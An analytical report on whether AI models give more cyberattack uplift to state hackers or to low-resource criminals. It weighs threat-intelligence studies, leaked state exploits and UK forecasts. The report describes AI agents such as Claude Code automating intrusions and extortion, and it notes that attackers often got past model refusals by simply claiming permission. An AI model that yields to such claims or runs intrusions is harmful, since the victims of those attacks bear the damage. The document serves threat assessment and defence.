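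Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences rather than error. If the skill grade and the rest of the score each had a reliability of 0.5 (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.56 between them would appear as 0.28. Errors that the two measures share would instead make skill and risk seem more closely related than they are, as would happen if an automated classifier and Claude both mistook impressive-looking code for a serious attack. Anthropic could measure these errors by having people grade a sample of the accounts without seeing Claude's grades.

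The selection of accounts could also have weakened the correlation between skill and risk. An unskilled user who does little harm attracts little attention, so the sample probably has too few accounts that are low on both. That would make skill and risk look less connected than they are among all attackers.

Guru and colleagues also removed the skill grade from the score and found that the ranking of accounts barely changed (correlation 0.96). This is reasonable evidence that Claude's skill grades did not determine which accounts ranked highest. But skill is only one of several components in a part of the score worth 35 points, and removing a small component from a total seldom changes the order much, so the result isn't evidence that skill is unimportant.

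A company deciding which accounts to investigate can sensibly give extra points when the interface is Claude Code, because agents can do more of an attack than chatbots can. But using those points to measure uplift treats a possible cause of uplift as if it were the result. A person who uses Claude Code to tidy up a fake login page gets the points whether or not the agent made any difference.

### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

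The study's most quotable result, the rise from 33% to 56%, depends on how many accounts crossed the line between low and medium risk, and a modest change in scores can move many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (another invented figure), an average increase of about six points would produce that rise. More use of agentic tools, or better information about victims, could account for some of that increase even if attackers gained no more from AI than before.

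The researchers acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. A calculation shows how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it. Suppose there were 1,000 lower-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts in each half-year:

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk accounts caught | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Higher-risk accounts caught | 100 (20%) | 255 (51%) |
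| Higher-risk share of accounts caught | 33% | 56% |

In this example, the company became about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk attackers, while the attackers themselves stayed the same. That would be a big improvement in six months, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, unless Anthropic moved its investigators towards the most dangerous accounts during the year.

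Changes in what people asked for are some evidence of a real shift. Observations of account discovery (listing a system's user accounts, usually after breaking in) rose by 8.9%, while those of phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more low-skilled and mid-skilled attackers use Claude in live operations. That increase is the study's most relevant finding about low-resource criminals, but better detection of activity inside networks would produce the same pattern.

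The researchers also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but neither a sample chosen for its detail nor a change in percentages can establish it. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers, since one attacker can use several accounts and several people can use the same one. Google found a Chinese-linked group using software that combines multiple Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so one AI company might see only a fraction of the group's work and mistake the group for a minor user.

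The study's main limitation is that it has no baseline without AI. 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but many of their owners could have bought or copied some instead, so the figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have had none. The researchers also don't compare states with criminals, so their results can't settle which group gains more.

The study gives good evidence that attackers who use Claude mostly ask it for help with preparation, and that a minority already use it inside victims' networks. It also gives reasonable evidence that an AI company shouldn't rely on how skilled a user seems when deciding which accounts to investigate.

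### Logs from attackers' own machines

Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, studied the same behaviour by collecting prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' computers. The attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos could therefore see how attackers used several companies' models, including requests that the companies might have missed.

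Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can accomplish with AI. Novices produced working malware, but it had limited functions and they struggled to improve it. Skilled users got the models to produce sophisticated tools. Axios adds that skilled hackers benefited from automated searches for zero-days, while novices had trouble getting beyond building their tools. However, it also reports that one developer of modest ability collected data from 54 systems.

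Talos and Anthropic measured different things, so Talos's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's correlation of 0.28. Talos judged what people managed to do with AI, and Anthropic scored how worrying their use of it was. Neither measured how much more the same people could do with AI than without it. Suppose that with AI, a novice's tools improve from 5 to 25 on a 100-point quality scale and an expert's from 70 to 90. The expert's tools end up far better, as Talos observed, but both have gained 20 points.

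The logs also come from people careless enough to leave their prompts on the open internet, and elite state operators are probably very rare among them. One of the three kinds of activity Biasini describes is vulnerability research, including work for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws. Some of the skilled users may therefore have been looking for flaws to report, so their success is weaker evidence about intruders. Talos's results on safeguards are more convincing. Attackers often got past a refusal by simply saying they had permission, and this happened with models from several companies.

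### What Google, Microsoft and Verizon add

Google's three reports of 2026 show that a finding about attackers' use of AI can go out of date within months. In February, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI, a judgement based on activity in the last quarter of 2025. By May, it was describing a move towards industrial-scale use, and its September report covered more autonomous uses in live operations. Anyone who quotes the February finding as current would be describing attackers who used the models of 2025.

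The September report also shows how a claim can grow as it spreads. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* explains in its text that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger, better-resourced groups. Its main example is a criminal campaign that collected stolen credentials in bulk and went from planning to execution in less than six hours. The example shows a gain in speed and scale, but not the depth needed to read a foreign ministry's mail for two years without discovery.

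The state cases in the September report are mostly less advanced than the criminal ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes one Chinese-linked group that tried to design an automated testing framework and another that was experimenting with an automated system for exploiting targets. But Google may learn about criminals' attacks from the victims, when the work is finished, and about states' projects from prompts, when the work has just begun, so the difference doesn't show that criminals are ahead.

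Microsoft makes the most direct comparison between tiers of attacker. Its *Digital Defense Report* for 2026, according to InfoCom, says that AI can cut the most advanced attackers' chain of attack from days to seconds, while it helps less skilled ones persist and tailor their deceptions. Clubic's *Microsoft prévient et alerte* (2026) describes the less skilled attackers' gain as a persistence that only intelligence services used to have. This is plausible, since an AI agent can keep trying after many failures. But "persistence" can also mean keeping access to a system for years, which is a different ability.

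Accounts differ on how much AI speeds up attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* gives a reduction from days to minutes for the stages after the first break-in, while the other account gives a figure in seconds. The two could both be accurate if they describe different parts of an attack, but they differ by a factor of 60, and neither comes with a comparison of similar attackers with and without AI.

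Breach statistics are an even less direct measure of uplift. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time. Microsoft's incident responders saw attacks on internet-facing applications rise from 15% to 24% of intrusions in a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). These increases fit the view that AI helps attackers exploit flaws, and Verizon says AI has shortened such attacks from months to hours. But we can't tell from the entry point whether an attacker used AI, and flaws could account for a larger share of breaches simply because companies got better at protecting passwords.

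A change in categories can also exaggerate a trend. Microsoft's figure for phishing rose from 7% to 23% of intrusions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that social engineering (tricking people into giving access) fell from 15% to 7% over the same period. Phishing is a form of social engineering, so investigators may have classified similar cases differently in the two years. If the two categories don't overlap, their combined share rose from 22% to 30%, an increase of 8 points rather than 16, so the phishing figure alone could overstate the effect of AI-written messages.

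### Where the reports agree

The main claims about each tier are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Less skilled or less well-resourced attackers | More advanced attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | More use of AI in live operations | Automation of many stages, in the case of GTG-1002 |
| Biasini | Working tools with limited functions and success | Complex tools and faster vulnerability research |
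| Google's September report, in SecurityWeek | Scale typical of better-resourced groups | Experiments with automated attack systems |
| Microsoft's 2026 report, in InfoCom | Persistence and tailored deception | Speed, scale and adaptation to the target |

The reports agree that AI helps both state hackers and low-resource criminals, and that much of the gain is in speed and scale. They also mostly agree that AI has not produced fundamentally new methods. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, examined eight AI-enabled attacks and found no new techniques. It concluded that AI had changed only who could run such attacks and how fast. CyberScoop drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's October 2025 report, in which attackers mostly added AI to their existing ways of working.

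This agreement deserves some weight because prompts, victims' networks and attackers' own computers are quite different sources of evidence. The reports don't agree on who gains more. Talos thinks skill makes a large difference, Anthropic's researchers think it makes a small one, and Microsoft describes different benefits for each tier without comparing their size.

The reports are also less independent of each other than they appear. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the data behind the 832-account study, so citing both Verizon's report and that study as evidence of how attackers use Claude largely counts the same accounts twice. Microsoft's report includes a 32-step attack on a simulated network without defenders, a description that matches AISI's test.

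### When detection differs between tiers

Counts of states and criminals can mislead badly if a company catches one group more easily than the other. In an invented example, an AI company finds 100 malicious accounts, of which 95 belong to criminals and five to states. It catches half of the criminals who use its models, but only 5% of the state operators, who are better at hiding. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the true numbers:

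| | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts caught | 95 | 5 |
| Share that the company catches | 50% | 5% |
| Accounts that exist | 190 | 100 |
| Share of accounts caught | 95% | 5% |
| Share of accounts that exist | 66% | 34% |

The company would see 19 criminals for every state operator when the real ratio is 1.9 to 1. This estimate depends heavily on the lower detection rate, the one for state accounts. If the five state accounts the company caught were only 2% of the total, there would be 250 of them, and states would outnumber criminals. Chance adds more uncertainty because the company caught so few state accounts. Even if it knew its detection rate was exactly 5%, the true number of state accounts could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230.

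Correcting the counts doesn't correct the estimate of uplift. Suppose 80 of the 100 state accounts belong to clumsy operators who save 20% of their time with AI, and 20 belong to careful operators who save 60%. The average saving is 28%. If the five accounts the company caught all belonged to clumsy operators, it would estimate the average at 20%. If careful operators gained less than clumsy ones, the estimate would be too high instead, and the company can't tell from the accounts it caught which group gains more.

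The correction also fails for private models. An AI company's detection rate for a state that never uses its service is zero, so the correction would require dividing by zero. The 100 state accounts in the example include only accounts on that company's service.

Companies could do more to estimate their detection rates. One option is to hire skilled testers to imitate each tier of attacker and record how many the company catches, although testers may not hide as well as real spies. Another is to compare two companies' independent lists of operations, a method that biologists use to count wild animals:

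> Estimated total = operations found by A × operations found by B ÷ operations found by both

If one company finds 40 operations, another finds 30 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total, including operations neither company found, is 100. The method assumes that the companies work separately. If the second company found six of those 12 only because the first told it about them, its independent list has 24 operations and the overlap is six, so the estimate rises to 160. Sharing information helps defenders, but it lowers the estimate of how many operations remain undetected. The method also can't count operations that one of the companies had no chance of seeing.

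Unknown motives create a similar problem in security firms' statistics. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with known motives to financial gain and 4% to espionage alone. These figures may understate espionage, because spies try to hide their motives while extortionists reveal theirs in ransom notes. Suppose investigators knew the motive in 600 of 1,000 incidents and classed 24 of them (4%) as espionage. If another 60 of the remaining 400 were also espionage, the true share would be 8.4%, more than double.

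### A checklist for reading a report

An assessor can ask the same six questions about any threat-intelligence report. When the publisher doesn't answer one of them, the last column gives the safest way to use the finding.

| Check | Questions to ask | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How did the publisher find these attackers, in what period, and why did it include them? | Treat the cases as proof that something happens, and not of how often |
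| Denominator | Is each percentage a share of accounts, attackers, incidents or observations? Did the categories or detection methods change? | Don't compare the figure with another report's, or call a change a trend |
| Attribution | What links the attacker to a state, and what separately shows their skill and resources? | Describe what the attacker did, and leave the sponsor and the OC level open |
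| Baseline | What could the same attacker have done with older models, purchased tools or more time? | Call the finding evidence of AI use, not uplift |
| Independent confirmation | Has anyone else seen the activity in different data? Did the publisher release technical traces that others can check? | Count all reports based on the same data as one |
| Publisher's interest | What does the publisher sell, and would this finding help to sell it? | Rely more on specific facts than on general warnings, and give extra weight to admissions that hurt the publisher |

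## Using leaked state cyber weapons as a precedent

Published reports on attackers' use of AI cover only a few years, which is too short to show what happens when a capability once limited to a few states reaches everyone else. Exploits built for governments have already spread this way after they leaked or changed hands. These cases show how quickly other attackers can reuse an elite tool, who those attackers are and how much damage they do, although exploits differ from AI models in ways that limit the comparison.

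### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The exploit let an attacker take full control of an unpatched computer over a network, without a password or any action by the user. According to iVerify (2026), a company that sells phone security, the NSA used the flaw for years and deliberately didn't report it to Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the exploit and published it.

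| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a patch | 31 days before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 74 |

WannaCry's victims had therefore had 59 days to install the patch, and NotPetya's had had 105. (Windows XP was an exception, because Microsoft no longer supported it and gave the public a patch only after WannaCry began.)

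EternalBlue was a state weapon, and other states carried out the two attacks that made it famous, although people often cite it as an example of criminals obtaining such a weapon. WannaCry was a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to the next) that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims couldn't get their data back by paying. It started with a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the same governments blamed Russia's military. North Korea and Russia deny responsibility.

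Criminals did use EternalBlue, and some were faster than North Korea. The security firm Proofpoint found that Adylkuzz, malware that secretly uses victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, was spreading with EternalBlue by 2 May, 18 days after the release, and possibly by 24 April, 10 days after it. Retefe, a program that steals from bank accounts, began using the exploit later that year. By early 2018, a mining operation called Smominru had used it to help infect more than half a million machines, and in 2019 the security firm ESET was still seeing attempted attacks rise. These criminals attracted less attention because a computer keeps working while it mines cryptocurrency.

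Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a group linked to China, had used NSA tools related to the leaked ones from March 2016, about 13 months before the Shadow Brokers' release. Symantec thought Buckeye might have copied the tools after observing an attack that used them.

### How much damage the attacks did

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Within days of the attack, Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, put the potential cost at $4 billion, including lost productivity, investigations and data recovery. The U.S. Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, expected less than $1 billion in the same period after the attack. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the National Health Service in England £92 million, including about £19 million for lost patient care and almost all the rest for IT work. The attackers collected only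 about $140,000 in ransoms, so even by the lower worldwide estimates, victims lost thousands of times what the attackers gained.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018, but the White House didn't publish its method. *Wired* also listed losses for six large companies, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, which add up to about $2.3 billion. More than three-quarters of the total therefore comes from other victims' losses or from estimation. The company figures are uncertain too, since *Wired* gave Merck's loss as $870 million, while Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

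The $10 billion also doesn't measure how much damage EternalBlue added. NotPetya used a second leaked NSA exploit and stole passwords that let it spread to patched computers. Without EternalBlue, it would probably have done less damage, but nobody knows how much less.

EternalBlue is also an extreme case. The Shadow Brokers published many other tools, including EsteemAudit, an exploit for remote access to old versions of Windows, but none became as notorious. An assessor who treated EternalBlue as typical would greatly overestimate the damage from the next leak, though rare disasters like NotPetya can still make up most of the total harm.

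### What the leaked code left to its users

EternalBlue let attackers break into computers. The Shadow Brokers' release included a program for launching the leaked exploits, and within about a month outside researchers had adapted EternalBlue for Metasploit, a free and widely used hacking toolkit. But criminals still had to find reachable machines, add malware that made money and keep control of it.

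WannaCry's developers got the worm to spread but handled the rest of the attack badly. They gave most victims one of the same three Bitcoin addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid. The worm also stopped if a certain web address existed, and a British researcher slowed the outbreak by registering it. Cryptocurrency-mining programs like Adylkuzz suited ordinary criminals better because they required no negotiation with victims.

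### Hacking Team's Flash exploits

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015, a hacker published more than 400 GB of its internal data. The files included exploits for unpatched flaws in Adobe Flash, which most web browsers then used to play video and animations.

Criminals were already renting exploit kits, packages that checked the browser of anyone who visited a malicious website and used whichever exploit fitted. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015) presents data from the security company F-Secure showing a rise in Flash attacks from 6 July, the day after the leak. Six kits added the exploit. Adobe released a patch on 8 July, and detections began to fall about two days later, but rose again as the kit Angler started using a second leaked flaw, which Adobe had not yet patched. F-Secure counts attacks its products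 detected, so these figures show attempts, not infections.

Some attacks continued after the patches. Zeus News' *Exploit Integration* (2015) records a kit called Spartan using the second flaw in September, about two months after Adobe fixed it.

The leaked sample came with extensive instructions but only opened the computer's calculator, a harmless way to prove that an exploit works, according to Vulners, a database of security flaws. Criminals had to replace the calculator with malware. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* found that one exploit kit used the flaw to install CryptoWall 3.0 ransomware. The kits' operators needed only a day or so to adapt the sample, probably because they already had websites, visitors and malware.

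Spies also reused the exploits. Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, found that an unknown supplier had built at least two tools for packaging the Flash exploits and shared them with several espionage groups believed to be in China. The paper calls such a supplier a "digital quartermaster". Each group could then use the exploits without doing the technical work itself.

### Coruna

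Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an exploit kit for iPhones running iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. Its 23 exploits form five complete chains, each of which can take over a phone that opens a malicious web page. The group, Google's team for tracking attackers, saw three users in 2025:

- In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of the kit in highly targeted operations.
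- In summer, UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group, placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in a particular area.
- At the end of the year, UNC6691, a group in China that attacks for profit, put it on a large set of fake finance websites and infected visitors wherever they were.

Researchers noticed criminals using the kit about ten months after they first saw it. The transfers between users could have happened earlier than researchers noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't know how the kit spread, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

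It doesn't name a developer either. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) says the developer was very likely the United States, and that someone leaked or stole the kit and resold it. In CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack*, iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole cites the quality of the code and comments that reminded him of insider jokes among American defence programmers. This is weak evidence, because style is easy to misjudge and can be faked.

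The link to an earlier spying campaign is stronger. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared the code with that used in Operation Triangulation, which had infected iPhones on Kaspersky's own office network. It is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Details of the two flaws used in both were already public, so Kaspersky's *Coruna* bases this conclusion on shared code rather than the choice of flaws. This is good evidence of a common developer but doesn't identify a country. Russia's government blamed the United States for Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment.

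A recent criminal case shows how such tools can leak. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia says in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that Peter Williams stole at least eight exploit components from his employer between April 2022 and August 2025. The employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million that also covered continuing technical support. The prosecutors don't mention Coruna, so the case doesn't show how that kit spread.

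In January 2024, nearly two years before criminals used Coruna, Apple fixed the browser flaw that the kit needed on the newest vulnerable phones. Coruna was therefore no longer a zero-day kit when criminals used it, but iVerify estimated that the attack still affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop.

The criminals had to do some of the work themselves. Their malware searched photos and notes for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, and it had modules for 18 apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks a language model may have written some of the malware's comments, which would mean AI helped complete a leaked tool. The evidence is weak, but this is a plausible use for AI. The criminals also carelessly put a debug version online, which revealed the developers' internal names for the exploits.

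### DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second iPhone tool, which combines six flaws to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Its developer is unknown, so it may not have been a state weapon.

In early November 2025, the group UNC6748 used DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia. DarkSword activity linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, appeared in Turkey later that month. By December, UNC6353 was using DarkSword against Ukrainians, about half a year after the group's first known use of Coruna. UNC6353 could therefore replace an ageing tool with one for newer phones, though as far as anyone knows it developed neither.

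The users' mistakes show that a group could have the code without understanding it. One version of UNC6748's loader sent the exploit for iOS 18.7 to every phone, whichever iOS version it ran. UNC6353 left a comment in Russian suggesting that it didn't know whether one step was still necessary. PARS Defense's version chose the right exploit and encrypted it in transit. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the developers may have fixed the loader between deliveries, so the errors don't prove that UNC6748 was less skilled than the others.

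Within a week of that report in March 2026, someone posted a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. iVerify's other co-founder said in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac that the files were ordinary web code that anyone could put on a server "in a couple minutes to hours". But a criminal would still need to attract visitors with vulnerable phones and profit from the stolen data.

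CyberScoop's *DarkSword's GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reports that up to 25% of iPhones still ran iOS 18. Not all of those were vulnerable, because iOS 18.7.2 and 18.7.3 had fixed several of the flaws DarkSword needed. Experts told CyberScoop that criminals were probably already using the leaked version widely, but they gave no count of victims. A better-documented user is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that used agents to rebuild its malware. Anthropic lists DarkSword among the group's tools but doesn't say where the group got it.

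### Comparing the cases

| | EternalBlue | Hacking Team's Flash exploits | Coruna | DarkSword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | NSA | Italian spyware company | Probably a state; iVerify suspects the US | Unknown |
| Route of escape | The Shadow Brokers published it | A hacker published the company's files | Unclear, perhaps resale | Unclear at first; later posted on GitHub |
| Time to first reuse | 10 to 18 days after release for Adylkuzz; 28 for WannaCry | About 1 day after the leak | About 4 to 6 months between the first two sightings | Less than a month between the first two sightings |
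| First reusers | Criminals, then North Korea and Russia | Criminals and espionage groups | Suspected Russian spies, then criminals | A surveillance company and suspected Russian spies |
| Skill still needed | Finding targets, controlling the spread, making money | Replacing the sample's calculator with malware | Running websites, writing malware to steal money | Attracting visitors, adapting the loader |
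| What ended its usefulness | Patches and new computers, over several years | Adobe's patches, mostly within days | iOS updates, except on old phones | iOS updates, except on phones without them |

The reuse times for Coruna and DarkSword aren't directly comparable with the other two, because they are measured from a sighting rather than a public release. Still, the cases suggest that how a tool gets out affects who gets it first. A public leak reaches anyone ready to use it, as exploit-kit operators were in 2015. A private sale favours buyers with money and contacts, which may be why suspected Russian spies had Coruna before criminals did.

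### How far the comparison with AI holds

A leaked exploit targets particular flaws, so it loses value as people install patches, but an AI model can write new exploits. For example, if a leaked exploit works on 40% of an attacker's targets at first and patching halves that share every three months, it will work on only 2.5% after a year. An attacker whose model turned each quarter's new security fixes into an equally effective exploit would still have one that works on 40%. GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks.

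This difference matters more for criminals than for well-connected spies. UNC6353 already had a way to get a newer tool when Coruna became outdated. A criminal with only a copy from GitHub would have to wait for another leak, and a capable model could remove that wait.

A developer can monitor or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, which nobody can do with a leaked exploit. Anthropic could stop GTG-20006 from using Claude, but it couldn't take back the group's copy of DarkSword. Nobody can monitor or withdraw a published open-weight model either, and open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Microsoft could block EternalBlue with one update, but to make a published model useless, software makers would have to find and fix every flaw it could exploit.

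Defenders also benefit when exploits and AI models are made public. Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* points out that a public exploit shows Apple and security companies exactly how an attack works. A public model lets defenders search their own software for flaws.

Using an exploit also risks giving the victim a copy, as may have happened with Buckeye. When an AI model writes the exploit, the victim may recover the exploit but not the model. A state can therefore use a private model widely without handing it to its rivals, though insiders like Williams could still steal it.

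The lesson about speed carries over, but AI can't make first reuse much faster than the day or so it took in 2015. AI could let many more people reuse a tool by helping with the parts that a leak leaves out. UNC6748's loader contained ordinary programming errors that current models can often fix, and Cole told CyberScoop that AI makes iPhone exploits easier to customise. An assessor should therefore test a model together with leaked tools, because testing each alone would miss attackers who can adapt an exploit only with the model's help.

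Unpatched systems matter just as much when attackers use AI. EternalBlue and Coruna did most of their known damage after patches existed, and Spartan was still using a Flash flaw months after the fix. A model that can only exploit known flaws could therefore cause serious harm, and assessors who wait until it can find zero-days would act too late.

Like leaked state cyber weapons, AI attacks that spread automatically can harm unintended victims. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but crippled companies around the world because nothing in the worm confined it to Ukrainian networks. An AI agent could check whose network it had entered before going further, which a simple worm can't do. That would protect unintended victims only if the operator wanted the agent to check and the agent identified the network correctly.

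EternalBlue is a poor guide to whether AI will help states or criminals more. Criminals seem to have used it first after the leak, but states used it in the most destructive attacks, partly because NotPetya was meant to destroy data rather than earn money. In April 2017, an assessor who considered only criminal use of the exploit would have missed the attack that caused the most damage.

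## Judging whether the main effect is wider access to mid-tier capability

The criminals who picked up EternalBlue got one very good tool and used it on unpatched machines, without gaining an intelligence agency's other abilities. AI could have a similar effect on every stage of an intrusion. On this view, over the next year or two it will add more by letting many people run competent intrusions than by letting the best attackers do new things.

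### Stating the claim precisely

A competent intrusion, in this sense, is a mid-tier one, which uses known weaknesses against targets without strong defences. The claim concerns the level that attackers reach with AI, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that attackers who are already at that level gain the most. Some invented figures show the difference:

| Group | People | Capable without AI | Capable with AI, if few novices succeed | Capable with AI, if more novices succeed |
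|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Moderately skilled | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Experts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **11,050** | **450** | **1,050** | **1,750** |

If 3% of novices succeed, AI adds 600 capable attackers, 400 of whom started with moderate skill. If 10% succeed, it adds 1,300, 900 of whom started as novices. Access widens in both cases, and the moderately skilled gain the most per person, at 40 percentage points. Whether most new attackers started as novices or with moderate skill depends on the novice success rate, which no published study appears to have measured outside a laboratory.

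Counting the intrusions that would not have happened without AI is the simplest way to compare the effect of wider access to mid-tier capability with what the best attackers gain. Comparing harm instead could give a different result.

### Who disagrees, and why

**The least skilled gain most.** An essay on Schneier on Security argues that computers have separated ability from skill. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. An attack like that required years of learning then, but now a person can have the ability without it. The essay adds that long training usually instils a moral code, which is why murderous doctors are rare, and that people who skip the training don't acquire the code. This is less convincing for hacking than for medicine, since criminal forums have taught hacking for decades without teaching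 ethics. The essay also concedes that AI models do better in skilled hands, so its argument is mainly about how many people become dangerous.

CSIS argues that mid-tier groups gain the most from AI. It relies on the security firm CrowdStrike, which considers moderately resourced groups "highly likely to benefit the most". Its examples are North Korea and Akira, a ransomware group that has hit more than 250 organisations. Such groups know enough to check what a model produces, but used to lack the staff to work at speed and scale. They are at OC3 or above on RAND's scale, so they are much stronger than the freelancer many readers would picture as mid-tier.

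The figures offered for this view are weak. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but that number would rise if more groups started using AI, even if they all made the same attacks as before. CSIS's main example is a scheme in which North Koreans use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology firms. AI helps them fake photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and keep up with three or four jobs at once. CSIS says these operations brought in about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The Bybit theft alone was about $1.5 billion, so the total probably covers far more than the job scheme.

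Anthropic makes the boldest claim, that state groups now differ from criminals mainly in intent rather than sophistication. It points out that a hacktivist, a criminal crew and a Russian espionage group each used AI agents to run campaigns against many victims, which would previously have taken teams of operators.

**Skilled criminals gain the most.** For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied criminals' conversations, drawing on a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. They found that AI coding tools mostly save time for people who can already program, while novices get more from ready-made scripts.

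### What the British government forecast

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two forecasts that are old enough to check. The first, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared on 24 January 2024 and covered the next two years. It rated the uplift for each tier at each stage of an attack:

| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
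|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

(On this scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate".)

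The central forecast held up: the threat up to 2025 came from better versions of existing methods. The judgement that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 also held up. The first AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, by GTG-1002, dates from September 2025.

The forecast for lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next) did worse. NCSC expected AI to give less-skilled attackers no help with it, but 54 of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study used AI for it. That doesn't prove uplift, but a forecast of no help is hard to defend now that intruders of modest ability are asking chatbots how to do it.

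NCSC also expected sophisticated use to depend on good training data, which only well-resourced groups would have. Attackers instead rented general-purpose models and connected them to public hacking tools. NCSC had allowed for this: it saw a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40% to 50% in British intelligence usage) that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

The second forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025 and still has time to run. Its judgements are holding to different degrees:

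- **Known flaws.** AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that nobody had updated, and the time from disclosure to exploitation, already down to days, would shrink further. Verizon's finding that flaws have become the most common way in fits this, though it doesn't show AI was the cause.
- **Novices.** Criminals would sell AI tools as a service, giving novices uplift "from a low base" in opportunistic data gathering and disruption. The direction looks right, but the size looks too small, because some people of limited skill have gone much further into networks than this suggests.
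- **Elite use.** Only highly capable states would "harness the full potential" of AI in advanced operations in the near term. That wording is almost impossible to test. It does fit poorly with GTG-10007's automated search for zero-days, since that team included students.
- **Automation.** Fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027, which means about 25% to 35%. In the attacks that Anthropic has described, people still choose the targets. But models have since completed long attacks on simulated, undefended networks by themselves, so the odds should be higher now.

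The May 2025 assessment appears to be the latest with separate judgements for different tiers. The centre's more recent advice, as summarised in the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, is that in the near term AI makes it easier and faster for attackers to find and exploit weaknesses. According to Schneier on Security, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date "in months, not years". That warning also applies to the centre's own forecasts.

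### What the operators could do before AI

The best-known criminal cases look like strong evidence for wider access, but their value depends on what the people involved could already do.

#### The extortion of 17 organisations

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The tool searched for targets, collected logins and moved through networks. It helped decide which data to take, examined victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

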